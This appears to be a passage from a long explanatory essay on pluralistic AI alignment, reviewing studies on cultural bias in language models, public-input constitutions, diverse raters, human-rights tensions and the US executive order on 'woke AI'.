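The law is an especially important alternative explanation for the Chinese results. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". An engineer at Baidu who privately admires the Hong Kong opposition still has to help build a product that complies. Even if Baidu replaced its whole staff with people who shared her views, its model might still describe opposition politicians in much the same way.

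Comparing companies in the same country largely removes the effect of national law. Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with progressive causes than Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI. Grok was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. In China, Alibaba's model was more favourable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's to those associated with centralized planning. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu was building for the Chinese market while Alibaba also wanted to compete abroad.

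The American companies hire from much the same pool of engineers, so differences in their staff's nationality or gender are unlikely to explain the contrast between Gemini and Grok. Decisions by a few managers about data, raters and instructions are a more plausible cause, although the study did not test this. The word "creators" in the title may therefore fit a company's managers better than its engineers.

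A developer's stated aims may matter too. Teuken, a German model, gave unusually progressive answers in French and Spanish, and its developers had set out to reflect European values better than English-centred models do. But either their aims or their training data could explain this result, since a team with that goal would naturally collect more European text.

The measurements also have weaknesses. Each model judged its own descriptions, so a difference in how models interpret praise could look like a difference in how they write. Only two models represented the Arab countries. The models did not all support the same languages, so some of the differences between regions may be due to language. The list of people included too many Westerners, especially Americans, and too few Africans.

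To find out how much developers' backgrounds matter, researchers could give several teams the same budget, intended users and legal obligations, but let each choose its own data, raters and written principles. They would need several teams from each background, because even teams of very similar people would make some different choices. They could start with small models, which cost far less to train than a commercial assistant.

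## Does consulting more people change how a model behaves?

Developers can also bring more perspectives into a model without changing who works for them. They can tell it where a user lives, train it further on a neglected group's answers, collect preferences from a wider range of raters, or let the public write the principles it learns from. Telling a model where a user lives doesn't change the model itself, while training it on principles written by the public can affect its answers on almost any subject.

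What counts as success depends on the goal. Pluralistic alignment means designing a model to reflect, present or adapt to several reasonable sets of values instead of one, and Sorensen and colleagues (2024) described three forms of it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one.

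- An Overton-pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable views. It might say that many people find comfort in prayer, while others find it in friends, routine or time. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a public considers acceptable.)
- A steerable model adapts to the user. If she has mentioned her church, it talks about her faith.
- A distributional model matches a population. If 60% of people in her country would prefer a religious reply, it gives one in 60% of such conversations.

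The third form suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but it is a poor way to comfort one person, because a devout user would get a secular reply 40% of the time. The second form requires knowing something about the user. Some companies already adapt their products to a whole country. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods.

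### Telling the model about people

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested how much mentioning a country changes a model's answers. They asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in 13 combinations of language and country, such as Spanish for Mexico and Arabic for Egypt. Each question came in four versions. One was the plain question in the local language, and the other three added the equivalent of "I am from Mexico", "Answer as if you are from Mexico" or "How do you think someone from Mexico would answer?"

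For each answer, they calculated

improvement = *d*(B, H) − *d*(R, H)

Here B is the model's answer to the plain question in English, R is its answer to the new prompt, H is the spread of answers people gave in the survey, and *d* is a distance from 0 to 1. A positive number means the new prompt brought the model's answer closer to those of people in that country.

| Model | Local language only | "I am from..." | "Answer as if..." | "How do you think..." |
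|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The models started at distances of 0.31 to 0.37, so even the best prompts closed only about a fifth of the gap. No prompt could close the whole gap, because each model gave a single answer while people in any country disagree. If a country splits evenly on a yes-or-no question, either answer is 0.5 away. Gemini's top score excludes the 21% of questions for which it gave no usable answer.

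The models did best when asked to predict other people's answers. The prompt "I am from Mexico", the version closest to what an ordinary user might write, had much less effect on three of the four models. Models evidently contain more information about other countries' opinions than they use when responding to someone from one of those countries. It is debatable whether they should use more of it. If a model rates God as more important because the user is Jordanian, that may be respectful, or it may be pandering to her presumed views. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on this.

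The prompts worked best where countries differ in well-known ways. Gains were large for Jordan, Egypt and India, and on questions about religion, but small for Britain, Canada and the United States, where Qwen's predictions were further from the survey results than its default answers. All the models were less accurate on questions about trust in institutions. For instance, GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and did not predict the unusually high trust that Chinese people report.

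A model built for a region was not necessarily better at predicting how people there would answer. Jais, an Arabic-centred model, scored −0.022 for three Arab countries, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.114. But Jais is small, so this is weak evidence of how well a large Arabic-centred model could do.

A country's name also gives little information about any one person who lives there. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) replaced it with short written descriptions of real people's values, based on individual World Values Survey respondents' answers to the questions behind the cultural map. They asked a model to answer other survey questions as each of these people would, and averaged the results to predict a country's answers. They tested 12 models on ten countries and territories, nine of which they chose because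 they lie at the edges of the map.

This approach predicted average answers better than naming the country or listing people's age, sex and education for most combinations of model and country. The improvement was largest for places that models usually represent badly, such as Ghana. Adding each person's nationality to the description made only a modest difference, which suggests that nationality had mostly been a rough proxy for values.

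The simulated populations still disagreed among themselves much less than real ones. The usual remedy is to flatten the model's probabilities, but this also pulls the average answer towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues added a correction:

*qₖ* ∝ *pₖ*^(1/T) × exp(β*rₖ*)

Here *pₖ* is the model's original probability for answer *k*, *rₖ* is that answer's position on the scale, and *qₖ* is the new probability. Values of T above 1 flatten the distribution, and β takes whatever value restores the original average. Suppose a model is fairly sure that people will answer 4 on a five-point scale, and T is 2:

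| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 2% | 7% | 80% | 10% | 3.96 |
| Flattened | 6% | 8% | 15% | 52% | 18% | 3.69 |
| Flattened and corrected | 3% | 5% | 12% | 55% | 26% | 3.96 |

The corrected predictions were about as varied as people's real answers. This is useful for simulating surveys, but it doesn't make an assistant's advice broader. The method also needs a survey of the population's values first. Some of its success may come from overlap between questions, since people's answers to the map's question about God are bound to help predict their answers to other questions about religion.

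### Training on a neglected group's answers

Further training changes the model itself, so it doesn't have to be repeated in every conversation as prompts do. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) tested whether further training could help the people whom a model represents worst. They described 63 kinds of people from China, Slovakia and the United States by sex, age and education. They then had three small models answer as each kind of person 100 times, rating how important God is in that person's life from 1 to 10.

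Like Santurkar and colleagues, they measured how far a model's answers would have to move to match people's. If everyone in a group answers 10 and the model always answers 7, the distance is 3/9, or 0.33. None of the models was closest to people from its own country. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, was further from Chinese people (0.436) than either of the other models was from any group. More than half of the Chinese respondents answered 1, but Qwen usually answered 7 or 8.

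Czolgowski and Iyasele then trained two of the models further, using the most common answers from the five groups that each model represented worst. The answers were to about 200 other questions, none of them about religion. They used LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and the training took less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor. The table shows the average change in distance, so negative numbers are improvements.

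| Groups | Bielik (Polish), trained on five American groups | Qwen (Chinese), trained on five Chinese groups |
|---|---|---|
| The five target groups | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other American groups | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Other Chinese groups | +50.2% | +27.6% |
| Slovak groups | −10.4% | +1.6% |

After the training, Bielik represented all five of its target groups better, but 20 of the 23 Chinese groups worse. The five groups it represented worst were all American before the training and all older Chinese people afterwards. An overall average would have hidden the losses for Chinese groups, because gains for Slovaks offset much of them and the total change across the 58 other groups was not statistically significant.

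Czolgowski and Iyasele take Bielik's improvement as a sign that it had learned how these Americans think, since the training data contained nothing about religion. But Bielik's answers moved up the scale for nearly everybody, becoming more accurate where people are religious and less accurate where they aren't, which suggests it learned something cruder. Qwen's failure is harder to interpret because it was a much smaller model and started further from its targets. The study also used only one test question, so it can't show whether training on one country's answers does similar damage on other subjects.

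Developers could avoid some of these losses by keeping the additions separate. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe an earlier project, OpinionGPT, in which one model had eleven sets of extra weights, each trained for a different group, and users could choose between them. They also cite Jinnai's finding that a model trained on English text reflecting Japanese moral norms did better on Japanese morality than one trained on Japanese text reflecting Western norms. Translating the usual training material into more languages may therefore achieve less than collecting material with different content.

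### A wider range of raters

Most models learn how to behave from people who rate their replies, so a natural remedy for narrow perspectives is to recruit a wider range of raters. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to represent the populations of Britain and the United States. They held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, often about subjects that people in their own communities disagree on. At the start of each conversation, up to four models replied, and the participant rated every reply on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

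Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to simulate letting different groups of people choose a model. They drew 100 participants at random, found the model those people rated highest, and checked how much everyone else liked it. Panels of only American men tended to choose models that suited the American sample as a whole less well than those chosen by representative panels. Panels of only white Americans chose models that suited the whole sample slightly better but non-white participants worse, which a developer who looked only at the average would have missed. Smaller panels also made worse choices, which is a drawback of representing every group with only a handful of people.

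No choice of panel would have pleased everyone. American participants preferred the most popular model's reply to three others only 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

These results concern the choice among finished models, and nobody trained a new model on the ratings to see whether it would treat people differently. Rankings based on 100 people were noisy, so some apparent regional differences, such as one Llama model falling seven places among participants from Asia, may be partly due to chance. All the participants were English speakers who do paid tasks online, and the sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

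A broad panel can only choose from the replies it sees, and Zhang and colleagues, working mainly at Meta, found that those replies are often too alike. They first surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and picked a favourite from four replies to each. The researchers had selected three of the four to express different values, for example traditional, secular and balanced. They then had 21 models answer the same requests freely.

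When the models answered in English, nearly all their scores fell in the secular, self-expression corner of the cultural map. Only 41% of the people's scores fell there. That comparison probably makes people look more varied than they are, because each person's position on an axis depended on only about seven choices, so even people who picked replies at random would have ended up some distance apart.

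Their test of the replies themselves is more convincing. Preference datasets usually offer raters up to four replies, which a model generates independently with some randomness. In sets of four, at least one reply expressed traditional values only 15% of the time and survival values 30% of the time. A rater who would have liked a reply about faith usually had none to choose, and her choice among four secular replies would record nothing about her religion. Increasing the randomness didn't reliably help, because it changed the words more than the values.

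When Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write all four replies at once and told it that the replies should "represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%, and the share with a survival reply rose to 53%. The models could already write such replies but rarely did so by default.

To see whether this mattered for training, the researchers took the opening prompts from PRISM, had GPT-4o act as a rater who always favours one kind of value, and trained Llama models on its choices. With PRISM's original replies, which came from 21 different models, the trained models expressed the favoured value hardly more often than before. With replies that one model had written to differ from one another, they beat the original Llama models in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. Because GPT-4o did the choosing, the experiment shows that a model can learn such preferences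 when the replies differ enough, but not what human raters would have taught it.

Meta has since released Community Alignment, a dataset based on this method, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people compared replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see where raters disagree. Developers must still decide how to handle those disagreements, because a single reward model can leave the minority's choices with little influence, however well the replies are designed.

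### Principles from the public

Members of the public can also write the principles that a model learns from. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when they do in *Collective Constitutional AI*, a collaboration between Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. They recruited 1,002 American adults who had some familiarity with generative AI, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants used a website to vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

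The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything that training on principles could not achieve, such as having the AI report crimes. That left 275 statements. Software then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and gave each statement a score:

consensus = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

The cut-off was about 0.72. A statement supported by 86% of both groups would score 0.74 and pass, but one supported by 95% of one group and half of the other would score 0.48 and fail. This stops a majority from imposing a principle that a minority rejects, but it also excludes any principle that matters only to a minority. The rule would be stricter in a population with more groups. With ten groups, a statement supported by 90% of each would score only 0.35.

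About half of the ideas in the resulting list also appeared in Anthropic's own. Compared with Anthropic's, the public's list put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and the needs of people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do rather than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each list of principles and kept everything else the same, including the data and the random seeds. The comparison is therefore unusually good evidence of what changing the principles does.

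| Test | Public principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 | 8 |
| Stereotypes, nine kinds | Lower on all nine | Higher on all nine |

The small gap in helpfulness was not statistically significant. On another rating, the public model scored 0 and the other model scored 22, which was only just significant. This rating appears as "harmlessness" in the paper's text but "harmfulness" in its table, so it is unclear which model people thought was safer.

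The two models also handled disputes differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, and the other refused to answer. On political opinion questions, however, the public model seems to have declined more often, which made its answers two to three percentage points less similar to those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Surveys that score a model by its resemblance to the public would therefore rate it worse, even though the Americans whose principles it followed had asked for impartiality.

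*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) presents the public model's performance as pointing towards a more democratic kind of alignment. The experiment shows that public principles need not make a model less capable. It is weaker evidence that the model does what the public wanted, because Huang and colleagues did not directly test whether either model followed its principles, and they left the model to settle conflicts between principles. The result also does not depend on who wrote the principles, since the training would have been identical if Anthropic's staff had written the same list.

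OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed a more international group of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, though about a third lived in the United States and all could read English. Each person ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, the company's written principles. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

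The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec reflects people's views. OpenAI acknowledges that the model applying the Spec had already learned from data about human preferences, so its judgments might have matched people's even where the Spec was vague.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, some written by a researcher and some by a model, and reviewed them internally. It adopted some, including one on political content, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). It held back proposals in two other areas, citing practical difficulties. Some of its caution was reasonable, because someone judging a single political message has no reason to consider the effect of a campaign generating a million of them. But OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. It also compared people's views with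 a document rather than comparing models trained before and after the changes.

### Who still decides

In each of these projects, participants answered questions, while researchers or a company chose the questions and decided what to do with the results. Huang and colleagues wrote the 21 statements that participants saw first, set the cut-off and reworded the winning statements as instructions. They describe many of these steps as subjective. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change to the document, and a group from several departments approves the final version. The company says it is still investing in collective alignment, but public input remains advice. Kirk and colleagues make a similar point about their own participants, writing that participation "requires being asked and being heard". Those participants do not usually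 share in the profits from models that learn from them.

Hiring could go further than consultation, because an employee can object to the questions themselves. She might ask why the raters must read English, or why nobody has tested the model on advice about ageing parents. But a junior engineer whose manager can overrule her also only gives advice. Consultation can also reach far more people. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people across five countries, and no company could hire a representative sample of those countries' populations.

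None of these studies isolated the effect of changing the developers. *Collective Constitutional AI* used a suitable design, changing one thing and holding the rest constant, but the same team built both models. Cowgill and colleagues compared engineers from different backgrounds, but the engineers' programs predicted maths scores rather than giving advice.

Researchers could easily find out more by reusing the public votes, which Huang and colleagues have released in anonymous form, along with the code they used to turn them into principles. Teams in Lagos, Seoul and San Francisco could each take the same statements and votes and decide for themselves what to remove, where to set the cut-off and how to word the result. If their lists differed, training a model on each would show how much a model's behavior depends on the people who run the consultation.

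## Would wider representation make a model's values better?

If teams in Lagos, Seoul and San Francisco turned the same public votes into different lists of principles, someone would still have to decide which list was best. Supporters of wider representation make three arguments for it, often without separating them. The arguments have different premises, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

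The epistemic argument is that including more people corrects errors. It assumes that some answers are better than others, that excluded people know or notice things developers miss, and that developers act on what they hear. Gabriel and Ghazavi appeal to John Stuart Mill, who thought everyone has only part of the truth. Standpoint theory and Hong and Page's simulations are attempts to explain why outsiders would have something to add.

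The legitimacy argument is that people have a right to influence a technology that strongly affects their lives, whether or not their influence improves it. If an engineer in San Francisco guessed exactly what Kenyans want from an assistant, there would be no error to correct, but Kenyans would still have had no say. The argument depends on AI companies holding a kind of power that needs public consent. A restaurant doesn't need its neighbours' consent to set its menu, because anyone who dislikes the food can eat elsewhere. AI companies can make the same defence as long as their users have real alternatives. That defence is weaker if every model gives similar advice, or if a government office uses one to handle people's claims.

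The justice argument is about who gets the salaries, profits, influence and useful services that AI brings. It holds only if the present distribution is unfair, not merely unequal, and inclusion would change it. Inclusion doesn't always change it. American women, for example, already hold many data annotation jobs, but these pay far less than technical ones.

Only the epistemic argument for wider representation implies that it will improve a model's values. Cowgill and colleagues found that programs written by women were no less biased than those written by men, which counts against one version of that argument. The finding has no bearing on whether women should get a fair share of well-paid jobs, or on whether the public should help to write a model's principles.

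### Representation and human rights

Wider representation may not improve a model's values, because some common beliefs are cruel. In the World Values Survey, 91% of New Zealanders said that a man is never justified in beating his wife, but only 23% of people in Tajikistan did. In about three out of four conversations with users in Tajikistan, a model designed to match national opinion would say that wife-beating can be justified.

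Zhou and colleagues, who cite these figures, tested whether less WEIRD models express more views of this kind. They put the survey's questions to five models and compared the answers with those of people in 66 countries. For each model, they ranked the countries by how closely their people's answers matched the model's, then correlated that ranking with the countries' rankings on each of the five WEIRD dimensions.

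GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM checked every answer for violations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three judges flagged it for breaking the same article. In the table, "WEIRD alignment" is the average of a model's five correlations, and the other columns show the share of its answers that violated each document.

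| Model | WEIRD alignment | Universal Declaration | ASEAN (South-East Asia) | Arab Charter | African Charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 0.24 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.18 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.17 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues report that BLOOM and Qwen gave more culturally varied answers but were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. Those figures match the percentage-point gaps between these two models and GPT-4 alone. GPT-3.5 was the most WEIRD model, yet it did about as badly as Qwen under the Universal Declaration and worse than BLOOM under all three regional charters, though the difference was slight under the African charter. The five models differed in age, size and post-training as well as in WEIRDness,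 so GPT-4's good result may only mean that OpenAI had trained it more carefully not to endorse sexist statements.

The gaps are also small. The percentages rise in steps of about 0.3 points, which suggests roughly 350 answers per model. BLOOM would then have about 13 more violations than GPT-4, few enough that a different selection of questions could have changed the order.

Some of the supposed violations report an abuse without endorsing it. When asked how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in "this country's elections", GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights.

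Two of the researchers checked 150 randomly chosen answers by hand, and the judges agreed with the final human verdict 91% of the time. However, if about 14% of answers were violations, a judge that never reported a violation would have been right 86% of the time. The two researchers agreed with each other on only 88% of the answers. They disagreed, for example, about whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights or is a personal preference.

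The choice of charters also matters, because it determines what counts as a better answer. Zhou and colleagues describe the Universal Declaration as having had broad support from 58 nations in 1948. But 58 was the United Nations' whole membership. Of those countries, 48 voted for the declaration and eight abstained, including Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the Soviet Union. Its drafters included Peng Chun Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon, so it was not a purely Western text. However, most of Africa was under colonial rule and had no vote.

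The regional charters partly make up for this, since governments in Africa, the Arab world and South-East Asia adopted their own. But several of those governments were authoritarian, and their citizens may not have agreed with the charters. The African Charter also includes a duty to support one's parents if they are in need, which the Universal Declaration does not, and the Arab Charter qualifies equality between men and women by referring to Islamic law.

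The study is therefore weak evidence that making models more representative makes them more likely to violate human rights. But the survey of people in Tajikistan still shows the underlying difficulty, because its results don't depend on a language model.

### Better by whose standard?

Moral universalists believe that some moral claims hold for everyone, regardless of what their society believes. On this view, wife-beating is as wrong in Tajikistan as in New Zealand, and representation is valuable to the extent that it helps developers find out what is right. Universalism explains how a popular opinion can be mistaken, but not how developers in one city could know whether their own opinions are. Listening to outsiders is an obvious way to start checking. Gabriel and Ghazavi raise the possibility that a whole society could be in moral error, and cite the philosopher Allen Buchanan's view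 that some institutions reduce this risk.

Moral relativists hold that moral claims are true only relative to a culture or some other framework. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association warned the United Nations against a declaration of rights based only on the values of Western Europe and America. Relativism supports the complaint that American values have no special authority in Nairobi. But if there is no standard outside each culture, making a model more representative can make it different but not better. It is also unclear which standard applies to a woman in Tajikistan who campaigns against domestic violence, and if it is that of the majority around her, she is wrong by definition.

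Gabriel and Ghazavi doubt that evidence and reason alone will persuade everyone to accept a single moral theory. They suggest looking for principles that people with different beliefs can all accept, which the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. A Catholic, a Confucian and an atheist might agree, for different reasons, that an assistant shouldn't help a man cheat his elderly mother. In 2020, Gabriel proposed a global version of this consensus for AI.

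Published codes of AI ethics already tend to agree on values such as transparency, fairness and privacy. Some of that agreement may be only verbal, since two people can favour fairness and still disagree about whether sons and daughters should inherit equally. A consensus also gives developers little guidance on the questions that divide people most.

People who can't agree on principles may still agree on a fair way to choose them, such as a vote with safeguards for minorities. People who lose a fair vote have a reason to accept a result they dislike. But someone must first decide who can vote, what the options are and which rights no vote can remove, and people disagree about those things too.

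Another possibility is to rely more on experts, who have a strong claim to settle medical facts. A doctor who specializes in old age knows more about dementia than a random sample of the public, and an assistant would give worse advice if it averaged the public's opinions. Experts have a much weaker claim to decide whether a daughter should give up her job, because it is much harder to say who is an expert on that. Philosophers are practised at finding bad arguments, but they reach opposite conclusions about what children owe their parents. Gabriel and Ghazavi also cite the criticism that statements of AI values already tend to promote a limited, "expert-driven" view.

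### Does representation mean obeying the majority?

In the Moral Machine experiment, millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. Gabriel and Ghazavi note that people in poorer countries tended to give more weight to the lives of high-status people, a view that is widely held but hard to justify. Critics of wider representation fear that it would require developers to build such preferences into their models.

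The best reply is that developers can learn from people without adopting the average of their opinions, just as a court hears witnesses without asking them to vote on the verdict. For example, wives can explain what it is like when a husband insists on always knowing where his wife is, which a national average of opinions on the practice would not reveal. Averages also hide dissenters. In Tajikistan, 23% of people said that wife-beating is never justified, and they belong to their country as much as everyone else there does.

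Keeping a model's perspective narrow doesn't protect against bad values either. GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD of the five models, agreed that a man should know where his wife or girlfriend is all the time.

This reply works better for the epistemic argument than for the legitimacy argument. If people have a right to influence a model, developers need a good reason to set aside what those people ask for. Constitutional democracies let majorities decide most questions while protecting some rights from them. Zhou and colleagues recommend something similar for AI, building human-rights principles into training alongside public feedback, though they expect this to resolve the conflict only partly. Some people would still find that a model's answers contradict their sincere beliefs. A company can defend this choice, but it can't also claim that its model reflects everybody's values.

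### Which kind of diversity?

Researchers who call for more diversity in AI usually mean nationality, language, race or gender. Many American conservatives think that the neglected kind is political. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

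- **Truth-seeking:** models should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** developers should not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a destructive ideology that distorts AI. Its examples include an unnamed model whose pictures changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order covers only AI that the government buys, and companies can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as a model's standing instructions.

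The order is in force, and agencies are still adding its requirements to their contracts. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance restates the neutrality principle without the order's words "such as DEI". It expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

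The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, set new contract rules for AI that take effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected to parts of an earlier draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). In a 20 October memo, the Pentagon called compliance with the White House's directives mandatory and supplied template contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

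One supporter, who worked with the White House on the order, defended it in City Journal, a magazine published by a free-market think tank. He argues that AI companies cannot avoid choosing values and can only decide which ones. He considers Anthropic's Claude perhaps the most left-wing model and attributes this bias to the values in its constitution, including those of the United Nations' human rights declaration, which Zhou and colleagues used to identify bad answers.

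Other evidence gives conservatives some reason for concern. Berg and colleagues found very few conservatives among alignment researchers, and Sap and colleagues found that raters' politics affected their toxicity labels far more than their race did. People who expect an all-male team to overlook things have similar reasons to expect the same of an all-progressive team.

The order has critics of several political persuasions. The digital-rights group EFF calls it an attempt to pressure companies into adopting the administration's own ideology. R Street, a free-market think tank that welcomes much of the administration's AI policy, sees a risk of government overreach.

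In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) supports the aim of unbiased AI but objects that the rules let companies evaluate themselves. She also doubts that the administration applies its principles evenly. Agencies were still using xAI's Grok widely in March 2026, although civil society groups had complained that it repeated claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and arguments used by Holocaust deniers.

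Rozenshtein (2025), in *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order*, calls complete neutrality a fantasy, because every choice of training data and feedback builds in values. He defends a weaker kind, in which a model doesn't volunteer firm opinions on disputed issues without making clear that it is doing so. He thinks the order is probably constitutional and its principles mostly reasonable, but that its attack on DEI reflects the administration's own ideological preoccupations.

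The City Journal essay's position on neutrality is harder to defend. If developers must always choose values, a "neutral" model reflects a choice too. The writer also wants models to be aligned with America's national interests, which is unlikely to seem neutral to a user in Nairobi.

The order doesn't require companies to hire conservatives or recruit conservative raters, and a developer could comply by training a model to avoid political opinions. Its results therefore won't show whether a wider range of political views improves a model.

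The epistemic and legitimacy arguments apply to both political minorities and people in neglected countries, because both groups may notice errors and have to live with the results. The justice argument may apply to them differently, since it depends on who has gone without power and benefits, not on who disagrees with the developers.

American politics also covers only part of the world's range of opinion. A model halfway between Democrats and Republicans could still be far from most Jordanians on religion. Models' answers are more secular than those of people in many countries, so a globally representative model would probably be more conservative about religion and family than today's models. That might please some supporters of the order and disappoint some advocates of global representation.

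### Who speaks for a group?

A company engages in tokenism when it appears to represent people but gives them no influence. For example, it might hire one Kenyan adviser, show her an AI assistant only after it is finished, and mention her in the announcement. A practical test is whether her objections have ever changed or delayed a product.

Even with real influence, she could not speak for a population of more than fifty million. People who share a label often disagree, as Wightman and colleagues found in Europe. Treating "the Kenyan view" or "the conservative view" as a single opinion would replace one narrow perspective with several narrow ones.

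A large and carefully chosen sample solves the problem of relying on one spokesperson, but it can't make people agree. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, shows how awkward this can be. Suppose three equally large groups consider how an assistant should answer the nurse in Nairobi who has a job offer in Canada:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
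|---|---|---|---|
| Village elders | Advise her to stay | Present both sides | Advise her to go |
| Counsellors | Present both sides | Advise her to go | Advise her to stay |
| Returned migrants | Advise her to go | Advise her to stay | Present both sides |

The elders and the returned migrants would rather the assistant advised her to stay than presented both sides. The elders and the counsellors would rather it presented both sides than advised her to go. But the counsellors and the returned migrants would rather it advised her to go than to stay. Whatever the assistant does, two-thirds of the people would rather it did something else. Consulting more members of each group would not resolve this. If the groups voted on two options at a time, whoever set the order of the votes could determine the winner.

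### Two questions about an ageing father

Wider input helps with some questions more than others. Suppose the nurse has decided to go abroad and asks how to arrange care for her ill father. A developer in San Francisco might expect a good answer to compare care homes with home-care agencies. People in Nairobi could explain whether families like hers can find or afford either, and what they do otherwise. A woman who has looked after her own parents might warn that "the family will take care of him" often means one unpaid daughter-in-law, so the plan should settle who stays with him at night. A nurse who emigrated earlier might add that the first months abroad are expensive, and that money may reach the family later than they expect. An older man might ask whether anyone has asked the father what he wants.

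People can accept all these suggestions without agreeing on what children owe their parents, and many of the suggestions can be checked. Together they would make the answer more useful to almost anyone in her position. The older man's question would also improve advice to a family in Toronto.

Now suppose she hasn't decided, and asks whether she should go. Her aunt believes a good daughter doesn't leave a sick father, while her best friend believes a good father wouldn't ask her to stay. Human-rights documents don't settle whether she should go. The Universal Declaration gives her the right to leave her country, and she could arguably fulfil the African Charter's duty to maintain her parents by sending money home.

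Better information might narrow the disagreement. If the aunt is mainly worried about medical bills, the Canadian salary could change her mind. But if she agrees with the friend on the facts and still thinks a daughter belongs at her father's bedside, asking another thousand people will only show more accurately how many hold each view. The assistant can explain both views and leave the decision to the nurse. Many developers would probably choose that answer, but it isn't neutral either, because the aunt thinks the decision belongs to the family.
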